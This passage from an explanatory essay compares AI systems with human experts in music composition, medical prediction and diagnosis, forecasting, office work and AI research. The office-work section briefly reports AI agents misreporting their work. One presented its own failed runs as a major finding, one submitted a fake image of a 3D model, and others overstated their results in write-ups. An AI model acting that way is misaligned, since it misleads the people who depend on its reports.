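David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, ran into the same difficulty. In 1981, stuck on an opera, he started a program that he hoped would suggest how to continue in his own style. Cope recalls in *Experiments in Musical Intelligence* that he knew too little about his style to define it, so he turned to classical composers. His first version followed rules for moving several voices together. The music was correct but lifeless, and every new style needed new rules. He therefore had the program, which he called EMI, work from a database of existing music.

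Selfridge-Field (2016), in *From Experiments in Music Intelligence (Emmy) to Emily Howell*, lists the main stages in order. With some details from other accounts, they are:

1. **Encoding.** Cope enters works of one kind by one composer, such as Bach's hymn settings, as lists of notes.
2. **Cutting.** The program cuts them into fragments, which may be only a beat long. It also records the notes to which each voice moved next.
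3. **Finding signatures.** It looks for short patterns that recur in several of the works, and keeps these whole because they make the style recognisable.
4. **Labelling.** It gives each fragment a function: statement, preparation, extension, antecedent or consequent. An antecedent sets up an expectation, and a consequent answers it.
5. **Planning.** It builds a new sequence of functions from rules, some of which appear in *Later Cope*, a set of notes from the University of Sussex. A statement can become an antecedent and a consequent. The antecedent can then become a preparation and an antecedent, and the consequent a consequent and an extension. The plan now reads preparation, antecedent, consequent, extension.
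6. **Recombining.** It fills each place with a fragment that has the right function and begins on the notes to which the previous fragment was moving.

Hofstadter summarises the method as "chop up; reassemble" and compares it to a jigsaw puzzle, where each piece has to fit its neighbours and also make sense in the whole picture. The method needs plenty of source music, because if only one fragment fits the next place, it will often be the one that came next in the original, and the program will copy the original.

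### Who could tell the difference?

In 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, the pianist Winifred Kerner played three short pieces to an audience at the University of Oregon. One was by Bach, and the other two were imitations of his style, one by the computer program EMI and one by Steve Larson, who taught music theory at the university. The Computer History Museum reports that the audience thought EMI's piece was by Bach and Larson's was by the computer. Larson called the result "very disconcerting".

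That was a single vote on three pieces. Hofstadter held similar votes at lectures around the United States and Canada, and usually about two-thirds of the audience picked the genuine Bach. If they were choosing between two pieces, half of those who couldn't tell the difference would have guessed correctly, so only about a third of the audience could hear it. Musical training didn't always help. At the Eastman School of Music, nearly all the composition and theory teachers took EMI's mazurka for Chopin's and Chopin's for the computer's.

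Hofstadter, who knew Chopin's mazurkas very well, was harder to fool. When he first played the EMI mazurka in 1995, he could easily have believed that a graduate student who loved Chopin had written it, but perhaps not Chopin himself (Hofstadter, *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer*). By that account, EMI had matched a typical practitioner, at least at short imitations. Chess programs had reached a comparable level earlier, in 1967, but music programs still reached it far sooner than Hofstadter had expected in 1979.

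Cope chose both the program's input and which of its output to keep, which makes all these results harder to interpret. In *Facing the Music*, Cope (1999) concedes that people composed the music in the database and judged the output. He usually rejected pieces that copied their sources too closely, and he regarded himself as the composer of EMI's works. EMI had produced more than 6,000 works by then, so if only one in a hundred was good enough to fool an expert, he would still have had at least 60 to play to audiences. Cope later put 5,000 of EMI's Bach-style chorales online. A random sample of these would be a fairer test than any concert, unless he removed the bad ones first.

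The performance also affected how people judged the music. The critic Stephen Smoliar gave the musicians much of the credit for a successful concert in 1989. Cope then released an album played by a computer-controlled piano to show exactly what the program had written, and reviewers complained that it sounded stiff. Some listeners disliked the music itself. Jim Aikin, writing in Keyboard magazine, recognised Mozart's turns of phrase but called the result "bad Mozart", and claimed that no program could ever write good Mozart.

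### Hofstadter's three worries

EMI upset Hofstadter because its mazurka moved him even though the program had never heard a note or felt anything. In his gloomier moods, he thought this might mean that Chopin, music or the human mind was shallower than he had believed.

EMI built its mazurka from Chopin's own phrases and habits, so much of the feeling may have come from Chopin, and listeners who are moved by it needn't conclude that music is shallow. Hofstadter took only a little comfort from EMI's dependence on earlier composers. If music still moves people after a program has cut it up and rearranged it, perhaps it consists largely of stock phrases, which would make it much less than he had believed.

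Cope replied that if he heard a soul in music at all, it was his own. On this view, a listener's emotion is poor evidence about who or what wrote the piece. That would be true of Bach's music too, whereas Hofstadter had always taken great music as a direct message from one soul to another. EMI shows that the feeling of receiving such a message can mislead, but it doesn't prove Hofstadter wrong about Bach.

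Cope also compared EMI with Deep Blue, because both programs drew on earlier work by people. The comparison overlooks Deep Blue's ability to find moves that no master had played and calculate where they led. EMI had no measure of success equivalent to winning a game, so it could not have recognised a mazurka better than any of Chopin's, even if it had written one.

### Songs from a written request

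Services such as Suno and Udio turn a short description, with or without lyrics, into a finished recording with vocals. The companies keep many details secret, but Meta published the workings of an earlier instrumental system, MusicGen, in 2023. It has three main stages:

1. **Compression.** A neural network turns sound into a much shorter series of codes. A recording with 32,000 measurements a second becomes 200 codes a second, so a three-minute track shrinks from 5.8 million numbers to 36,000. A second network can turn the codes back into nearly the same sound.
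2. **Training.** Another network learns to predict the next codes from the earlier ones and a description of the track, much as a language model learns to predict words.
3. **Generation.** Given a new description, the system produces new codes step by step and converts them into sound.

Other generators start with random noise and gradually remove it until what remains sounds like music that fits the description.

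These systems produce the tune, the arrangement and the performance together instead of writing a score for someone to play, which avoids Cope's difficulty with stiff-sounding pianos. Their progress fits the rule that machines do well where examples are plentiful. Suno said in a 2024 court filing that it had trained its models on tens of millions of recordings.

In October 2025 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults in eight countries for the streaming service Deezer (Deezer, 2025). Participants heard two AI songs and one real one, and 97% couldn't tell the difference, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Only 3% passed, whereas someone who guessed "AI" or "human" at random for each song would get all three right 12.5% of the time. Unless the survey counted a lot of "don't know" answers as failures, at least one song must have misled people, perhaps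 because the human song sounded artificial. The figure could have been very different with three other songs.

In *Echoes of Humanity* (2025), Flavio Figueiredo and colleagues asked listeners to pick the AI song from each of several pairs. The listeners did little better than chance when the pairs were random, but clearly better when the two songs were similar. Differences in genre and mood probably hide faults that are easier to hear when the songs are alike. So AI songs are often hard to identify, but listeners can sometimes tell them from human ones.

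### Liked and sought out

Deezer's blind test measured whether listeners could identify machine-made songs, not whether they enjoyed them or would look for more. Charts come closer to measuring that, but a place on one can mean very little. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by an AI act called Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's chart of country downloads with about 3,000 sales, because few people still buy downloads.

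The same month, a song by Xania Monet entered a Billboard radio chart, which at least shows that stations chose to play it. Monet is an invented singer. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes the lyrics and makes the recordings with Suno, which generates most of the music and the voice.

Charts may also become less useful as evidence of how popular AI-made songs are, because more charts may exclude them. In January 2026 a largely AI-made song topped Spotify's Swedish chart, but the country's official chart excluded it. In the Ipsos survey, 52% of people thought fully AI-generated songs shouldn't share the main charts with human-made ones, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026).

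Streaming figures are more informative. According to Wendel, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day by October 2026, more than half of all new music on peak days. Michigan Public (2025) put the figure at nearly 30,000 in August 2025. But these tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. Fraudsters typically use software to play tracks repeatedly and collect the royalties. If 85% of those streams are still fraudulent, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up only about 0.15–0.45% of all Deezer streams.

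That is very little for half of the new music, although most human-made tracks also find hardly any listeners. Deezer also lowers the figure by leaving fully AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations and playlists. The company sells its detection software, so it benefits when people worry about AI music. Its researchers did look for signs of a new musical scene behind the uploads, but Manuel Moussallam, the head of research, told Michigan Public that they hadn't found one and that much of the material was essentially spam.

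People do sometimes keep these songs. The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand* reports that about 57% of the more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026 had at least one fully AI-generated track in their library. In a survey, 74% of streaming users believed they had none in their playlists. However, a small number of AI tracks could account for the 57%. If everyone had 500 songs and the AI tracks were distributed at random, they would need to make up only 0.17% of all songs to produce that figure.

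Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, said listeners replay AI songs they like as they would any others, but feel "much less attachment" to the artists behind them. This is one executive's summary, but it fits the other figures. Some of these songs are good enough to like, yet few people seem to look for them. The weaker attachment may not matter to a company that needs background music for a shop, but it probably matters to a singer who lives on concert tickets and loyal fans.

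### Why a symphony is harder

A pop song lasts three or four minutes and repeats its chorus. A symphony often lasts half an hour or more, and its composer may expect listeners to notice when a theme from the opening returns twenty minutes later in another key. As with novels, the number of possible connections grows much faster than the length. EMI's method was weak at making these long-range connections. *Early Cope*, another set of Sussex notes, says EMI's results could be good locally but often lacked higher-level structure.

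The composer also has to decide which instruments play each note. Even a four-note chord shared among twelve kinds of instrument allows 12⁴, or 20,736, arrangements. Many are unplayable or ugly, but a large number remain, and they sound very different from one another.

There are also far fewer symphonies to learn from. Bach left several hundred chorales, while Beethoven completed nine symphonies, and his style changed a great deal between the first and the last. Jordanous (2011), in *Computer Models of Musical Creativity*, therefore criticises Cope for having EMI write a Beethoven-style symphony from earlier works and ignoring the sketches that Beethoven left for an unfinished one.

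Testing the result also takes a lot of work. Eighty musicians who rehearse for six hours and play for half an hour put in a total of 520 hours for a single hearing, so nobody can generate 500 symphonies and have an orchestra try each one.

### Who composed what

People have still used computers to write for orchestras in several ways, and the machine's share varies enormously.

| Work | What the machine produced | What people did |
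|---|---|---|
| Symphony in the style of Mozart, 1997 | A complete symphony | Cope wrote the program, and Mozart's works supplied the material |
| *Mahler*, an opera, 1999 | The music and its orchestration | Cope chose the subject and fitted words to the music |
| *Transits – Into an Abyss*, 2012 | An orchestral score | Researchers wrote the program and its musical rules |
| Beethoven's Tenth, 2021 | Many possible continuations of sketches | Beethoven wrote the sketches, and a team selected and assembled the continuations |
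| *already and not yet*, 2026 | Live responses to the players | Tod Machover composed the symphony |

EMI couldn't set a text to music, so Cope fitted the words of the opera *Mahler* to the finished score. He made several English translations of German letters by Mahler and others and used whichever fitted best. EMI scored the opera for a large orchestra, soloists and two choirs, basing the orchestration mostly on Mahler's symphonies.

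Iamus, a computer at the University of Málaga, composed *Transits*, which the London Symphony Orchestra recorded. It started with simple coded descriptions of pieces rather than existing works, altered them at random, developed them into full scores and discarded those that broke its rules. The *Illiac Suite* also used guess and check, but on a much smaller scale. Iamus had already produced *Hello World!* in 2011, a trio for clarinet, violin and piano that is arguably the first full-scale work a computer composed without human intervention. Only the writing of the score was free of intervention, because people had already decided what counted as acceptable music. *Transits* is good evidence that a machine can write something an orchestra can play, but it is a single piece in a modern style, not a symphony in several movements.

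The Beethoven project is famous mainly for its title. Beethoven left only fragmentary sketches for a tenth symphony, and Deutsche Telekom backed a team of musicologists, composers and programmers who tried to complete it. The musicologists interpreted the sketches. The AI system, trained on music by Beethoven and his predecessors, proposed continuations, and the composer Walter Werzowa combined the ones he thought worked. An orchestra in Bonn premiered the result in October 2021.

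Ahmed Elgammal, who led the AI work, wrote that an audience including music scholars couldn't tell where Beethoven's phrases ended and the machine's began. That suggests the system could continue a phrase convincingly, at least after someone had chosen the best attempt. It is weak evidence of whether the machine could plan a symphony, because people did most of the planning. Barry Cooper, a musicologist who had made his own completion of the first movement in the 1980s, heard an early excerpt and didn't find it a convincing reconstruction.

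Tod Machover's *already and not yet* is a human-composed symphony that uses AI. Dizikes (2026), in *Tod Machover’s new symphony plays with AI while reflecting on democracy*, describes Machover as the composer and credits two MIT doctoral students, Manaswi Mishra and Ana Schon, with work on the AI systems. The Boston Symphony Orchestra gave the premiere on 22 October 2026 under Kent Nagano. In BroadwayWorld's *Tod Machover's ALREADY AND NOT YET to Premiere at Boston Symphony Orchestra*, Machover says the AI becomes prominent only in the second and third movements. In the second, it creates variations on solo lines as they pass through the orchestra. In the third, it draws on the whole orchestra to create a sound that spreads into the hall.

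Mark Swed reviewed the half-hour work for the Los Angeles Times in *How an orchestra's experiment with AI can make for a better democracy* (2026). He called the score brilliant but thought the AI's responses in the second movement were ordinary electronic mimicry, which became interesting when the players took them as a challenge. Mishra operated the system from within the orchestra, and Nagano could cut it off when it was dull, so it was closer to an instrument than to a composer. Machover has said he never set out to learn whether AI could make art by itself, so it would be unfair to call the piece a failed attempt at that.

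None of these five works could settle whether a machine can write a good symphony unaided, because Cope, Werzowa and Machover all shaped the results, and *Transits* isn't a symphony. In a stronger test, experts would compare complete symphonies without knowing who wrote them. It would include every score the machine wrote, or a random sample of them. The lack of a convincing result would be weak evidence that machines can't do it, because orchestras are expensive and few people have a reason to pay for the experiment. Software instruments would make the test much cheaper, but judges might object to the playing, as judges did with Cope's piano.

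## Expert judgement in medicine, forecasting and office work

Predictions about people are easier to test than symphonies, because patients eventually recover or don't, and students pass or fail. This allowed psychologists to compare experts with formulas early on. By 1954, three years before the first complete chess program, simple formulas that anyone could work out by hand were matching trained professionals at several kinds of prediction.

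The American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). They compared clinical prediction, in which a professional weighs up what is known about a person, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed formula does so. The studies covered outcomes such as students' grades, offences by prisoners on parole and patients' recovery. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the professionals or better.

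In one of these studies, from 1943, Theodore Sarbin compared a formula's predictions of first-year grades at the University of Minnesota with those of counsellors. The formula used only a student's rank at school and score on an aptitude test, while the counsellors also had an interview and further tests. For men, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with actual grades, against 0.35 for the counsellors' (1 would be perfect and 0 useless). For women, the two were almost level, at 0.70 and 0.69.

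### How a formula scores a patient

In 1965 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg published a particularly simple formula for classifying psychiatric patients as psychotic or neurotic from a personality questionnaire. Hospitals of the time called patients psychotic if they had lost touch with reality, and neurotic if they were anxious or distressed but had not. The questionnaire has several scales, and the average person scores 50 on each. Goldberg's formula adds three of these scores, subtracts two others, and classifies the patient as psychotic if the total is 45 or more. The table applies it to two invented patients.

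| Scale | Add or subtract | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie (presenting oneself too favourably) | Add | 50 | 48 |
| Paranoia | Add | 72 | 60 |
| Schizophrenia | Add | 78 | 66 |
| Hysteria | Subtract | 62 | 75 |
| Psychasthenia (anxiety and obsession) | Subtract | 70 | 78 |
| Total | | 68: psychotic | 21: neurotic |

Goldberg compared the formula with 29 judges, 13 of whom had doctorates in psychology, on 861 patients. The formula was right about 70% of the time, the average judge 62% and the best judge 67%. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) report in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* that the judges improved when they saw the formula's answer, but every one of them would have done better by always following it.

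Much of the formula's advantage comes from always giving the same answer for the same profile, which a person may judge differently on different days. Goldberg later built formulas that imitated how individual clinicians weighed the scores, and most did better than the clinicians they imitated.

Meehl also described when a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a professor will probably go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken a leg. The observer should ignore the prediction because the formula does not account for broken legs. Such exceptions occur, but professionals seem to find too many of them, because the judges in Goldberg's study became less accurate when they departed from the formula.

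William Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than professionals on average. They did substantially better in 33–47% of studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6–16%. The results were close in the rest. Professionals did worse relative to the formulas when they had an interview with the person to draw on.

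That is strong evidence that formulas match typical practitioners at this kind of prediction. But people did part of the work by deciding what to measure, and sometimes by observing the patient. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979), Robyn Dawes argued that experts are much better at choosing relevant information than at combining it, which is what the formulas do.

### Why hospitals didn't use MYCIN

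MYCIN, a Stanford University program from the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Its developers drew its several hundred if-then rules from specialists. Under one rule, if an organism was rod-shaped, grew without oxygen and didn't hold a certain stain, there was evidence of strength 0.6 that it belonged to the group *Bacteroides*. If a second rule supported the same conclusion with strength 0.5, MYCIN would combine them as 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. The developers had gone a long way towards reducing the diagnosis of these infections to written rules, although economists still cited medical diagnosis in 2003 as work that people couldn't reduce to such rules.

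Victor Yu and colleagues (1979) tested the program MYCIN in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*. They collected treatment plans for ten patients with meningitis from MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, three less senior people and the patients' own records. Eight outside specialists then judged the plans without knowing that one set came from a computer. They found MYCIN's plans acceptable 65% of the time. The five specialists scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, and a medical student scored 30%.

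The results show that MYCIN was about as good as specialists at choosing treatment from a written case. Its lead over the best specialist was two judgements out of 80, on only ten patients, which is too small to show that the program was better. The judges often disagreed with the specialists too, rejecting more than a third of even the best one's plans.

No hospital used MYCIN for routine care, mostly for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. A doctor had to spend around half an hour typing answers to its questions, often copying them from paper records. It ran on a large shared computer at the university and covered only a few kinds of infection. Someone would have had to keep the rules up to date, and nobody had settled who would be responsible if its advice harmed a patient.

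Hospitals all over the world use the Apgar score, which the anaesthetist Virginia Apgar introduced in the early 1950s. Staff give a newborn 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs, such as heart rate and breathing, and a low total means that the baby needs help. Scoring takes about a minute, requires no equipment and leaves the staff in charge.

An inaccurate system can also spread if it fits well into existing work. Epic, which sells medical records software, included a program that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) found that it missed 67% of sepsis cases at one large hospital, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients there.

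In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a person. This leads to worse decisions if the algorithm is better. But the sepsis program shows why a doctor might reasonably want evidence from their own hospital before relying on one.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

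Studies of formulas make experts look worse than they are in some jobs. The psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who sensed danger in a burning building, and nurses who noticed infections in premature babies before the blood tests came back. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement. The two expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that intuition is trustworthy under two conditions:

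1. The situation contains regular patterns that connect what the expert can see to what happens next.
2. The expert has had long practice, with prompt and clear feedback.

Chess meets both conditions, because its patterns are stable and players get feedback on their moves. Picking shares fails the first, because whatever patterns exist are weak and soon change. In medicine, feedback varies by specialty. Anaesthetists see how a patient responds within minutes, whereas radiologists may never find out whether they missed something. In either case, experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

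Machines need regular patterns too, but they can use much weaker ones. Suppose a sign points to the right answer 55% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. Over 100 cases, chance typically moves the result by about 5 points, so a person could not reliably learn from that experience that the sign is useful. Over 10,000 cases, chance typically moves it by only about half a point, so the sign's 5-point advantage is clear.

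Machines can learn without prompt feedback, as long as someone eventually records the outcome. A radiologist may have to wait two years to learn about a missed tumour, but a developer can start with ten-year-old scans and look up what happened to each patient. Radiology is therefore hard for people to learn from experience but well suited to machines. The reverse is true of a fire commander's judgement about when a burning floor will collapse, because nobody has a large dataset of such floors with the collapse times recorded.

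Misleading feedback harms both human and machine judgement. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, but it existed because doctors sent these patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the program to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients at greatest risk. The developers caught the problem because they already knew that asthma is dangerous.

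### Reading mammograms

The best recent evidence on medical images comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published the results in The Lancet in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the riskiest, and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

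| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The groups were almost the same size, and false alarms were no more common with AI. According to the trial's earlier results, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is hard to interpret. The AI group had 65 more known cancers in total, but women were assigned to the groups at random, so the other group presumably had many similar cancers that were still undiscovered. Some of these will appear at the next screening. Others might never have caused any harm, and finding them raises the percentage without helping anyone. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better sign of what the radiologists missed. The AI group had 11 fewer of these (12%), a difference that could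 easily be due to chance.

The trial is good evidence that software can replace most second readings without missing more cancers. It doesn't show that software can replace radiologists, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. That arrangement avoided several of MYCIN's problems, since nobody had to type in the case and a doctor remained responsible.

### Language models and diagnosis

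Language models can read a doctor's notes directly, so they don't need a separate system for each disease. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and let a random half of them use GPT-4. The doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, which is not a meaningful difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. This resembles Goldberg's study, because a doctor who overrules a more accurate system loses much of its benefit.

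In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur and colleagues asked an OpenAI o1 model and two experienced doctors to diagnose several dozen real patients from their records at a Boston emergency department, at different stages of each visit. With only the information available on arrival, the model named the right condition, or something very close, about two-thirds of the time, compared with about half the time for the two doctors. Other doctors graded the answers without knowing where they came from. The model is now several generations old, so current ones are probably better. But the model and the two doctors all worked from written notes, so somebody else had already decided what to ask the patient and what to record.

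In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models given the full descriptions directly named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who used their usual methods, such as a web search. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

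The most practical test took place at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, where OpenAI's software ran inside the record system and interrupted clinicians only when it detected a likely problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the software over 39,849 visits. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the software. There was no clear difference in how patients felt afterwards, though most people who visit such clinics recover anyway.

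### Forecasting world events

Political forecasting meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions less well than almost any other expert work, because the patterns are weak and the answer may take years to arrive. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 experts. On average, the experts did little better than guessing and worse than simple statistical rules. Later tournaments identified a few people, known as superforecasters, who do much better year after year. AI forecasts are usually compared with theirs.

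ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests both groups on events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have read the answer. It uses a version of the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

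In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. Forecasts that were always 28 percentage points from the outcome would score about 0.08, and forecasts that were always 32 points away would score about 0.10. The leading models had already overtaken the general public and were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate they would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

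Extrapolating a straight line from past scores is no substitute for measurement, but GPT-4.5 is now so far behind the leading models that its deficit against superforecasters is weak evidence that today's best models also trail them. It seems reasonable to treat the best models and superforecasters as roughly level at the end of 2026, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions. Even in 2025, the size of the superforecasters' lead was hard to judge, because some events are nearly random and no forecaster could get close to a perfect score of zero.

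A Brier score also measures only part of a forecaster's job. The organisers choose the questions, define the possible answers and set the dates. An analyst advising a government has to notice which question matters before anyone asks it.

### Office work

Office workers often have to decide what a task should be as well as do it. GDPval, a test OpenAI released in 2025, mostly measured performance on tasks that were already defined. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote assignments based on their own work, and other experts compared the results without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. Claude Opus 4.1 came close to matching the professionals, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. The models did less well in occupations that involve working out what a client really wants. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What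 do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, warn that high scores on tests of this kind don't mean AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are too self-contained.

Epoch AI, which published Brand and Burnham's report, has since tested models on its own employees' work. *How close is AI to taking my job* describes the first attempt, in February 2026, when the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over three tasks to AI agents and they failed all of them.

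The October version had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each of six models got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task.

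The models did best at coding and data analysis, and they could suggest promising directions for research. Their failures mostly involved deciding what mattered. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the point was hard to see. Epoch's designer had drawn a clean, simple chart. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of their answers so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a major finding about the models' abilities.

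In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six more recent models. None reached the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

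This last weakness makes the others harder to fix, because a model that can't recognise better work can't identify what to revise. It also limits the use of models as examiners. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a design project in which GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image of a 3D model. An examiner had to open the project and inspect the actual shapes to catch the fake, and an AI judge that can't reliably use the software won't do that.

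One serious fault can spoil a whole piece of work, even with an average of 82%. If a task has 20 requirements and a model independently meets each one 90% of the time, it meets all 20 only 12% of the time. This pattern appears in AA-Briefcase, a test built from projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. The leading model in mid-2026, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on just 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

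Epoch's averages may also understate what the models can do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks as models master them, its average can stay low even as models automate more work. The models also had only one attempt and, unlike a new employee, could not ask a colleague what a chart was for.

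People who use the new models every day describe a similar unevenness. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the model turned a small programmable keyboard into a games console on the first try. It also planned a business after screening 22 ideas and reading public agendas from 201 local governments, though only customers can show whether the idea is good. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often struggles to work out what the user wants.

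OpenAI's figures on its own research staff fit less well with the idea that checkable work is always easier for machines. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing software to run models for users, even though programmers can test software. Perhaps the software was harder than the messages, or a mediocre summary causes less trouble than a mediocre program.

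### Inventing a training method

Epoch's other test set a much higher standard. It asked whether AI could match a new idea in AI research that people had recently published and the model had never seen. The idea was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way for a model to learn from its own mistakes. It works roughly like this:

1. The model attempts a problem and receives feedback, such as an error message from a program it wrote.
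2. The same model rereads its attempt with the feedback in view, and estimates afresh how likely each word should have been.
3. Training adjusts the model so that it gives similar estimates without seeing the feedback.

SDPO can learn even when every attempt fails, unlike ordinary training on verifiable rewards, because the feedback shows which parts went wrong.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, measured how much of SDPO's improvement over the ordinary method the agents' own inventions produced. GPT-5.6 Sol's achieved 15% and Claude Fable 5's 2%, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. If the ordinary method scored 50 on a test and SDPO scored 60, those results would correspond to scores of 51.5 and 50.2. The agents' write-ups also overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully matching SDPO, but they already knew about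 the method, so their results are weak evidence of invention.

The agents could write the code and run the experiments, but they lacked a good new idea. Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw much the same when it gave several models a research problem and no internet access. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the best runs combined elements similar to those in published work. But the models differed a good deal in which experiments they chose and how sensibly they read noisy results, which suggests that this part of judgement can improve even while originality doesn't.

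Fifteen per cent is a poor result against SDPO, but SDPO is unusually successful research. Most researchers who try to improve a training method never publish anything as good, and the comparison leaves out their failures. Epoch's test therefore shows that these models fell short of a strong human result on one problem. A comparison with typical researchers would have to give a group of them the same problem and computing budget, without knowledge of SDPO, and count how many got past 15%.

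## Survey forecasts of the order, compared with what happened

AI researchers have also forecast which tasks machines would master, in much more detail than Simon or Hofstadter did. In the spring of 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, AI Impacts and its partners wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 answered. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results. The survey covered 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems, but only a small random group was asked about each, and just 27 people forecast when machines would write a bestselling novel.

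*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the next two rounds, which repeated the questions. In 2022, 738 researchers took part. In 2023 the team invited authors from six publication venues and offered them $50 each, and 2,778 took part, so each task got about 250 estimates. AI Impacts ran a fourth round in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. It had 1,580 usable responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), and staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

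The surveys asked when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. That is a sensible question to ask researchers, but the answers are hard to check because a task can be feasible for years without anyone attempting it.

The tasks also had very different thresholds of mastery, as worded in AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016). A laundry-folding robot had to match the median employee of a clothing shop. A program had to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. A novel had to be good enough for the New York Times bestseller list. The order of the tasks therefore depends partly on where each threshold was set, and laundry folding would presumably have come later if the robot had to match the world's best folder.

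### How the answers became dates

The researchers turned the answers into one date per task in four steps:

1. Each respondent gave three points. Half of them said how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half gave the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years.
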